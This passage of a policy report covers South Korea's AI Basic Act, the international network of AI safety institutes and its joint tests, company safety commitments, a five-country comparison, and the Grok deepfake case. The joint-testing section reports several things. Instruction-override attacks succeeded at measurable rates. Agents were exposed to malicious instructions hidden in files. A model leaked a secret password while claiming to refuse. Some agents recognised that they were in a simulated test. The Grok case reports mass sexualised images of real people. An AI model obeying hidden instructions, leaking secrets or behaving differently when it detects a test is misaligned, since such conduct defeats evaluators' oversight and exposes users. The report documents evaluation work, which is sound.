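The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI covers mainly systems that work without a person's active involvement, so the category is narrower than the list of areas suggests. Hiring software counts if it is fully automated, and a health service counts if medical staff cannot actively intervene. Driving systems count from Level 4, where a car can drive itself without a person ready to take over.

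The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses other than Level 4 cars met the definition, and that it had written the rules for future risks.

Hospital software that suggests a diagnosis but leaves the decision to a doctor will probably fall outside the Act's high-impact category. This approach relies on doctors to resist automation bias. Software in the highest-risk class of medical device is covered if it acts on its own, but complying with the medical products law may satisfy much of what the Act requires, so that manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

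### A lender's loan decisions

Suppose a lender uses AI to score people who apply for loans. The high-impact test would go roughly like this.

1. Is the use on the list? Yes, because the Act names loan assessments.
2. Does the AI have a significant effect? The guideline covers certain kinds of loan review that AI significantly affects. The answer is fairly clear if the software rejects applicants by itself. If a loan officer sees the score and then decides, the lender has to work out how much the score influenced the result. If officers almost never depart from the AI's recommendation, the lender could not safely argue that they make the decisions.
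3. Is the lender an "AI business operator", the Act's term for the companies it regulates? An operator either develops and provides AI, or uses another developer's AI to provide AI products or services.

The Act may fail the applicant at the third step. If the lender built the software itself, it could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. According to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who described this case at a seminar in November 2026, warned that the lender might then count as neither kind of operator and see no need to tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know that software scored them can hardly challenge the score. Kang said that the law should rule out this reading, but did not say that it exempts such lenders.

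If a lender buys the software from a supplier, the ministry's guideline treats the supplier as the operator and the lender as the "user" whom the supplier must protect. The loan applicant is classed only as a person affected by the system. Park describes the same problem with a recruitment tool, where the Korean law protects the company that is hiring, while EU law protects the job applicant.

The ministry adopted this reading to spare ordinary businesses, such as banks and hospitals, from complying with an AI law. But those businesses know how they use the system and deal directly with the people it affects, while a supplier may not know how the system is used or whom it affects. The guideline recommends that operators also consider affected people, but Park thinks this adds to the confusion because the Act gives no clear basis for it. He argues that a court could still read "using AI" in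 its ordinary sense and hold a bank responsible.

### Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations

The third set of duties covers very capable models. Article 32 applies to an AI system if it meets three conditions in the decree:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could broadly and significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights.

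Developers can measure the first condition in several ways. The safety guideline allows a theoretical estimate, a statistical one or a count based on hardware logs, according to Baker Botts. A common theoretical estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives

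6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the threshold.

Some existing models very probably meet the compute condition. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry said in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met it yet, but that it expected some to do so soon. Park cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. He cautions that such figures are speculative, but the ministry could be right only if both were several times too high. Developers have since released more powerful models. Park knew of no Korean model above the threshold.

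The other two conditions require judgment. A leading general-purpose model would surely count as state of the art, and its ability to help with cyberattacks would make it hard to deny that its risks are broad. A developer could still dispute this third condition, so the test leaves more room for argument than the EU's presumption based on compute.

Developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the ministry the results of this work. Article 32 does not require them to get the ministry's approval before releasing a model.

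Park shares the concern that a training threshold leaves out the computing a model does when it answers questions. He also finds the safety guideline too vague for developers to know what would satisfy the ministry.

### Foreign companies, defence and national security

The Act applies to activity abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company without an address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

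- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying one of the ministry's orders

The representative answers the government's inquiries and handles safety reports, according to the law firm Cooley. This gives Korean officials a local contact, which British and Japanese officials might also want, but not control over a model whose developers and computers are in California.

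The Act excludes AI for defence and national security. Its duties therefore do not apply to a military system that selects targets, however dangerous the system may be, and any such duties would have to come from a separate law. The government plans to fill this gap first when it writes new AI laws.

### Investigations, orders and small fines

The ministry can investigate a company that may have broken the rules and order it to correct the problem. Cooley says the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety. This is a considerable power on paper, and UK AISI has no equivalent.

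The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley lists four grounds: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. For breaches of the duties on high-impact AI and very large models, the ministry normally has to issue an order before it can impose a fine. Other fines don't require an earlier order, so Jie's report that the ministry can fine only companies that have ignored one is too narrow.

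For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine would be 0.003% of that revenue. The maximum is no higher for disobeying an order to suspend a service. Like Japan's government, the ministry therefore depends on companies wanting to protect their reputation and stay on good terms with officials.

The ministry has also set a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it generally defers investigations and fines. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties already apply, so any company that released unlabelled fake videos in March 2026 broke the law, though it probably faced no fine.

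### The AI Safety Institute

Seoul hosted an international AI summit in May 2024, and South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute that November inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. The institute existed for more than a year before the AI Basic Act took effect and gave it a legal basis in Article 12. UK AISI still has no comparable legal basis.

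The OECD describes the Korean institute as a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. Under the Act, it researches and analyses those risks and supports cooperation on safety, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Cooley says it also develops standards. The institute also takes part in joint tests with foreign counterparts.

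The institute's clearest contribution to the Act is the guideline for very large models, which the ministry assigned to it when dividing the drafting of the guidelines among several agencies. The guideline lists the ministry and ETRI as publishers and covers methods for measuring compute, monitoring and red-teaming a system, and dealing with incidents.

For a frontier model, the institute advises on how to assess the risks, the developer carries out the assessment, and the ministry receives the results. If the results are inadequate, the ministry decides whether to issue an order or a fine.

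This arrangement lets researchers work with companies without having to punish them, which is one of the arguments against turning UK AISI into a regulator. It also gives the institute's advice more force than UK AISI's, because the ministry can back it with an order. But Article 32 requires the developer to submit the results of its own safety work, and contains no provision for giving the institute access to the model. Unless the ministry asks for more, it will judge a company by the company's own account, as Chinese regulators often do.

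*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the American think tank ITIF, criticises the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" and favours having the institute test systems already in use. Such tests could find problems that depend on how a hospital or bank has set up its software, whatever the size of the model. They would come too late for a model that is dangerous as soon as its developer releases it, so they would work better as a supplement to Article 32 than as a replacement for it.

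Much of the new system was unfinished when the institute began this work. The Stimson Center judged the preparations in 2025 insufficient, including work on the bodies the Act called for.

### Confusion in the first year

Many companies were still unsure of their duties eight months after the Act took effect. The Electronic Times (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them (46%) about notice and labelling. It also found companies confused about high-impact AI. Inquiries are as much a sign that companies want to comply as that they are struggling, but labelling content ought to be one of the simpler duties in an AI law.

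The Act's text is less clear about high-impact AI. Kang asked whether the category includes software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically. The Act names hiring, but employers also use AI to assign work and evaluate staff. Kang complained that companies can't predict which of these uses count as high-impact, and did not want all of them included.

The ministry has started to revise its guideline on high-impact AI. It hopes to finish in January 2027 and intends to publish the new version by mid-2027 at the latest, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). If it misses the January target, the grace period could end before companies know how the ministry will apply the most complicated part of the law.

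At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said that the Act did not deal adequately with compensation or with dividing blame between the developer of an AI agent and the company that runs it. Jung suggested keeping records from which investigators could reconstruct an accident, and deciding in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Jung also warned against adding rules before studying their costs and effects.

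### Nine bills in six weeks

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Seven of them appear below, as described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

| Lead sponsor | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety |
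| Kim Hyun | Make companies set limits on an AI agent's permissions and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems |
| Chae Hyun-il | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
| Lee Hoon-ki | State that developers may train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young | Exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Make developers add machine-readable marks and service providers add visible ones |
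| Jeon Jong-deok | Count AI that strongly affects job placement, work assignments or personnel management as high-impact |

Another bill would add children and teenagers to the groups the Act treats as vulnerable. On 7 August, two of the nine bills were open for public comment and the other seven were with the science committee.

Kim Sung-won's bill would change the oversight of frontier models the most. It would let officials designate a model based on its capabilities, even if its training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This would answer the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger. Someone would have to test models well enough to justify a designation, and the safety institute is the obvious candidate.

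Ahn's proposal is more modest, but it would fix a flaw in the present law. A developer can build a hidden mark into a model's output, while the company that runs the app controls what its users see, and the law does not divide the work this way.

The amendments South Korea has adopted have mostly promoted AI. The Assembly passed one set on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The parts that needed further rules came into force on 21 July 2026. They ask public bodies to consider AI products first when buying goods and services, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily (2026). In the draft rules, this group included jobseekers, farmers and women returning to work after a career break, as Shin & Kim noted. Another amendment, passed in October, requires anyone who builds AI training data in government projects to share it through the public platform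 AI Hub, according to Newspim (2026).

### Existing laws before new ones

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council to which Park belongs, adopted a framework for future AI laws. Under it, ministries should first amend the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the rules made under them, and write a separate law only if that is not enough. The committee wanted to bring some order to the Assembly's AI bills. Members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

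The framework allows exceptions for defence and national security, which may get their own law because the Act does not cover them, and for subjects on which industry needs a law quickly, such as AI data centres. For companies, the committee prefers to clarify existing rules rather than add duties. But it promises to legislate quickly if AI misuse poses a real danger to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with.

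This approach suits a country that already has a general AI law with unclear terms. Another law with its own definition of an AI company would add to the confusion. The weakness of the approach is that it mostly reacts to dangers after they become real. The committee partly compensated for this by creating a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan. Another task force will work on cyber resilience.

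### Objections from companies and rights groups

Start-ups object mainly to the cost and uncertainty. Before the Act took effect, a report by the Startup Alliance, an industry group, found that many start-ups were poorly prepared and knew little about it. The rules for high-impact systems cover almost nobody this year except makers of self-driving cars, but they could cover many others in three years. Industry expects more systems to become high-impact as the technology improves, according to Digital Today.

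Park has identified a more specific unfairness to start-ups, which often resell another company's AI. The ministry's guideline makes resellers responsible for much of the user protection and human oversight, so a five-person firm could owe duties to a large bank with more money, more lawyers and much better knowledge of how it uses the product.

The government replies that it regulates as little as possible, and points to the grace period, the help desk and the guidelines. This is a good answer to fears about fines, which are small and mostly deferred, but a less convincing one to complaints about uncertainty, which the guidelines help cause. On 8 December 2026 the Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation had asked for a longer grace period, arguing that the government should not fine companies before settling the detailed criteria. Small firms and start-ups also said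 they were not ready.

Rights groups think the Act requires too little. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, said the day after it took effect that it ignored people's safety and human rights. They want the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. The National Human Rights Commission had opposed any delay to the Act and asked for stronger protection of human dignity in the decree. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* similarly said that an early draft of the decree made the Act's regulatory side "largely symbolic".

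The labelling rules affect every company that offers generative AI in Korea, and the ministry can suspend a service, so calling the Act "largely symbolic" goes a bit too far. But the criticism is fair for high-impact AI, since the ministry said that hardly any current system qualified.

The strategy committee has partly accepted the groups' argument about whom the law should protect. In its final action plan of February 2026, the committee tells the ministry to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" as well as users. It also calls for a clearer division of duties among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. Those changes would extend the law's protection to the loan applicant. They would probably also restore some of the duties on banks and hospitals that the ministry had tried to avoid imposing.

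A study group that the ministry set up to improve the Act has been working on amendments for about eight months, with separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. Its draft would fix the Act's inconsistent terms and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, the Electronic Times reported on 9 December. It would leave AI agents under the existing law.

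## Joint testing and shared commitments among the safety institutes

The British, Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean safety institutes belong to an international network that compares how its members test AI. The network has published three joint exercises, which were trials of testing methods. The institutes did not use them to decide whether any model was safe to release.

### Ten members and a name without "safety"

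Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, joint testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part.

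American support was in doubt a week after the launch, when *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported concerns about the future of the US institute. The US kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that American work on AI safety has since expanded to include national security.

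The US co-led the first joint exercise, contributed analysis to the second and stayed out of the third. However, American representatives attended the network's July 2025 meeting, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the US was still a member a year later.

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The name probably also suited the US government, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

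### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public tests that were already too easy for leading models, because they wanted to compare their procedures. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

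| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different methods of extracting the final answer. A limit that is too low can cut the model off before it finishes a correct solution, and a correct solution counts as an error if the software extracts the wrong number from the reasoning.

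The gap in reading comprehension came from deliberate choices. Only the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time tuning its instructions to the test. Wording matters here because F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer matches the expected one) with recall (how much of the expected answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the expected answer is "1912" and the model's output is "It sank in 1912". One of the output's four words matches, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is only 0.4. The same model would score 1 if the prompt instructed it to give just the year.

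A regulator with a 90% pass mark would have failed Llama on Singapore's first maths score and passed it on the corrected one. A country that wants to accept another's tests therefore needs the prompts, settings and transcripts as well as the score. Institutes can share these freely for school maths, but they are much more reluctant to do so for tests of biological weapons knowledge, where accepting each other's results would save the most work.

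### The same prompts in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which the network announced in February 2025. The larger part of the exercise tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

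The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, though the tests in some languages used only part of it. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model classified each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language checked the results.

Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. When Japan ran the tests itself, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. However, both models handled privacy better in some other languages than in English.

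The judge model was too lenient. Human reviewers found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese responses unacceptable, and the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that people had accepted, so its rejections were useful, but its approvals were weak evidence that a response was acceptable. In a French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge counted this reply as a success even though it contained the password.

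The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either. Korean reviewers disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds, and only one person checked the Telugu responses. Reviewers could also see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced theirs.

Translation could change what a prompt tested. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". Even with a perfect translation, the right response can depend on local law. One prompt involved the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain. Supplying the poem may therefore be legal in Canada and illegal in Britain.

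The exercise also tested Mistral Large on cyber security, using over 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on the prompts before testing avoided much of the work of reconciling results, which had slowed the first trial.

### Agents, fraud and cyberattacks

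The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two parts. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cyber security.

In Singapore's part of the joint testing, two unnamed models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but exposed the model to a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third kind, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password, was easy to carry out unsafely.

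The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from about 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety and are less alarming than they look beside the previous exercise. In English, technical failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore improve its score without becoming any safer.

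Two models acted as judges this time. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some agents noticed that the environment was simulated. One of them created a fake identity for a social security application, then advised using such simulations responsibly. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, which makes both good and bad results less reliable.

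For the cyber security part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 professional-level hacking challenges and 79 easier tasks, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference, but one model performed worse when its output was more random.

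One model used up its computing allowance in about 81% of its failures on the hard challenges, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. UK AISI has found elsewhere that larger allowances change what agents can solve, so this result probably depends on the model. Repeated attempts were clearly worthwhile, because one model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

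All three exercises used models that are now far behind the frontier, so their lessons about method are more useful today than their scores. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found no later published exercise. They also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. No published record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether the two countries chose this role, but an institute that only writes and marks tests will struggle to check a result it doubts.

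### What companies promised in Seoul

The institutes test models, but companies have made the main international promises on frontier safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

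Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below that level. The details were due before the French summit of early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Because the companies set their own thresholds, two of them could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

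Ten months after the French summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories included Samsung, IBM, Mistral AI and all three Chinese companies: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Several of the published policies omitted central parts of the promise. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's gave no halting conditions. METR compared the policies' contents, which are easier to check than whether a company follows its policy when a profitable model crosses a threshold. All twelve policies allow for revision, so a company can change a threshold that becomes inconvenient.

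The commitments led most signatories to describe their precautions publicly, so outsiders can hold them to what they published. But the commitments set no penalty for a company that publishes nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. California has since adopted one such measure, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

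### China's association of institutions

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the network. Its counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas UK AISI is a single organisation with its own budget and testers. Foreign institutes can reach a broad range of Chinese experts through the association, but even after signing an agreement with it, they may still have to arrange testing with one of its members.

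With China absent from the network, Australia's team checked the Mandarin responses in the multilingual exercise and Canada's checked the Cantonese ones. The Canadian team judged them by the laws and customs relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. That standard is reasonable for Canada but a poor guide to how the models would serve people in Guangzhou. Foreign testers can already examine open Chinese models after release, as they did with Kimi K3, so joint testing with Chinese institutions would be most useful for unreleased models, though that would require far more trust than a shared maths test.

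### Common methods or common standards

The network has so far concentrated on common methods for running and reporting tests. A common standard could go further and set which tests a model must take and what result is good enough.

In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should define their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and describe their methods so that others can repeat the test. They had not settled how flexible a common report template should be or how much information evaluators should share. Canada's institute later argued for sharing as much as possible, except details that could help someone misuse a model, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

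The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It advises evaluators to score all models by the same criteria, but allows them to vary the prompts when testing the most each model can do. It also advises them to check an automated judge against human verdicts on a sample, which the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

The document covers only existing tests that software can score. It leaves out agents, red-teaming and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, which produced many of UK AISI's most worrying results. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although the founders named this as a shared task in 2024. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

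Common standards would let a developer take one test instead of ten, and would let countries with small institutes rely on larger ones. The second exercise also showed that reviewers need detailed criteria in advance for their verdicts to be comparable. Britain wants UK AISI to propose international standards as part of its work towards the Manchester Compact.

A fixed test can quickly become useless, as Zero Energy nearly did, and its correct answers sometimes depend on local law. Most of the institutes also lack the authority to decide how much risk a country should accept. If the network set pass marks anyway, the few members that run the models would have the most influence over those marks, and Kenya would have little.

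For now, the network can realistically supply testing methods, but governments will have to agree on any pass marks themselves. A regulator can give the methods legal force by adopting them. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance could help a developer show that its evaluations meet that standard. A shared report format would be a sensible next step because it would let a regulator in Seoul see how testers in London reached a score before deciding whether to trust it.

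## How the five countries compare in scope and enforceability

Of the five countries, only China makes a company pass a review before opening a chatbot to the public. South Korea imposes binding duties but lets companies launch without permission. Developers in the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore decide when to launch, and laws such as those on privacy and online safety apply once people start using the product.

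Britain and Singapore have no general AI law and rely on online safety law when an AI product does harm. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users share content with one another. These include some chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Singapore has codes of practice with a similar purpose for designated social media services and app stores.

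The first five rows of the table cover laws in force. Companies have no legal duty to follow the guidance in the sixth row, and the proposals in the last row had not become law by early December 2026.

| | China | United Kingdom | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Services covered by the Online Safety Act, including some chatbots | AI providers, with extra duties for high-impact AI and very large models | Anyone who develops or provides AI, or uses it in business | Designated social media services and app stores; organisations that handle personal data |
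| At what moment? | Before launch for chatbots, after launch for recommendation algorithms | Before significant changes to a service, then continuously | From launch; throughout the life of very large models | When the government asks | While the service operates |
| What must the company show? | Filing documents and a security assessment | An assessment of the risks from illegal content | Notices and labels; safety results for very large models | Cooperation, which the Act does not define | An annual report on safety measures, for designated services |
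| Who can stop it? | The CAC | A court, if Ofcom applies | MSIT, if a service threatens safety | Nobody under the AI Promotion Act | IMDA can order the blocking of especially harmful content |
| What is the maximum penalty? | Suspension; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | 30 million won, mostly deferred until at least January 2027 | None | S$1 million under the social media code; up to 10% of local turnover for privacy breaches |
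| Guidance and voluntary testing | A recommended standard that companies need in practice | UK AISI tests by agreement | Ministry guidelines | Business guidelines and J-AISI's guides | IMDA's frameworks and testing kits |
| Proposals | A general AI law | Powers to demand access and stop a release; no bill yet | Nine bills, including one on high-risk models | Safety duties, orders and penalties | Stronger measures for high-risk uses, under study |

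The countries rank differently from row to row. Japan's Act covers the most businesses but requires the least of them. Britain has the largest maximum fine for a big company, but it applies to failures to deal with illegal or harmful content, so a developer whose model helped someone break into a bank's network would not face it.

### One chatbot in five countries

Suppose a developer in California trains a frontier model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It releases the model worldwide as a public chatbot and offers an API, which a travel company in each of the five countries uses to build a booking assistant.

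In China, the developer must complete a filing before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign online services, which are outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack controls on sensitive content. If the product also contains a search or ranking algorithm, that algorithm needs a separate filing.

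The Chinese travel company can't use the lighter registration route unless the developer's model has a filing, so it would probably build on a Chinese model that already has one. If the developer launched without filing, the CAC could have other agencies block the chatbot, and app stores could refuse to carry it.

South Korea requires no approval, but the developer must prepare notices and labels before launch. It must also assess the model's risks by then if the model meets all three conditions for very large systems, which it very likely does. A developer with a million daily users in Korea needs a representative there.

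The Korean travel company must itself tell customers that they are dealing with a machine because, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act covers businesses that use AI as well as AI developers. After launch, MSIT can investigate either company, order corrections and suspend a service that threatens safety.

In Britain, UK AISI would ask the developer for early access. The developer could refuse and launch anyway, and the institute could then test the public version. Ofcom's role would depend on the chatbot's design. In February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot is entirely outside the Online Safety Act if it meets three conditions:

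- Users can interact only with the chatbot and not with one another.
- It does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them.
- It cannot generate pornography.

The travel company's assistant might count as a search service because it searches several airlines' websites. The much more capable model behind it could be outside the Act if its developer offered it as a plain chatbot without web search. This test makes sense for a law about what people see online, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

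Neither company has to do anything before launching in Japan. After launch, the government can ask both companies for information and give them advice. The proposed amendment would mostly affect the developer. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the amendment's duty to prevent cyberattacks appears to be aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Singapore's guidance is mostly for the travel company. IMDA would advise it to limit what the assistant can book without the customer's approval, and to test the assistant on invented customers first. The privacy regulator could fine either company for mishandling personal data, but no authority has a general power to stop the release of a frontier model.

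### Open weights, internal use and hiring software

If the developer publishes the model's weights and runs no chatbot, testers no longer need its consent, but no regulator can recall the copies. The duties fall mainly on the company that turns the weights into a product. In China that company would have to file. In South Korea the developer would still have safety duties if publishing weights counts as providing AI, but the ministry would find the Korean travel company much easier to deal with. The travel company may not know how the developer trained the model or what dangers the developer found, so it would have difficulty answering for either.

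Almost none of these rules apply to a model that only the developer's own engineers use. China exempts internal use, and so did South Korea's draft decree. Britain has no law on it, though UK AISI tests some companies' internal safeguards by agreement. Japan's Act seems to cover a company that uses AI in its own business, but it requires only cooperation. A model used only in California also has no users in the five countries, which weakens their claim to jurisdiction. This is probably the most serious gap in the rules, and the Hugging Face break-in is an example of it.

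The ranking changes again if the developer sells software that employers use to rank job applicants. In China, whether a developer must file depends on the software's influence over the public. A tool that only recruiters see has little such influence, so the developer would probably not have to file, though Chinese privacy law would still apply.

On paper, South Korea has the strictest AI rules for the hiring tool because it names hiring as a high-impact use, but the ministry's guideline limits those rules to fully automated hiring. In the other three countries, an applicant would have to rely mainly on privacy or discrimination law. None of the schemes is strict about all three systems: the chatbot, the internal model and the hiring tool.

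### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also available on his social network, X. Around New Year 2026, users had it alter photographs of real people, mostly to put them in revealing clothes. Rahayu Mahzam (2026), a junior minister at Singapore's digital ministry, said in *Opening Remarks by MOS Rahayu Mahzam* that this was worse than earlier cases because Grok could create the picture and automatically publish it on the user's X account.

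The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexually explicit images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026). About 23,000 of the images involved minors.

Britain acted first among the four countries where authorities responded. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service. On 15 January it added that X had reported new measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

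The Act let Ofcom investigate the sharing of images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app and website, because people using those were interacting only with the chatbot. This limit applied even though the same model could produce the same picture on X.

Two other laws covered part of this gap. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, opened investigations into X and xAI over the processing of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful images (ICO, 2026). Sharing such images was already a crime, and three days later creating or requesting them also became illegal under a 2025 data law named in SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026).

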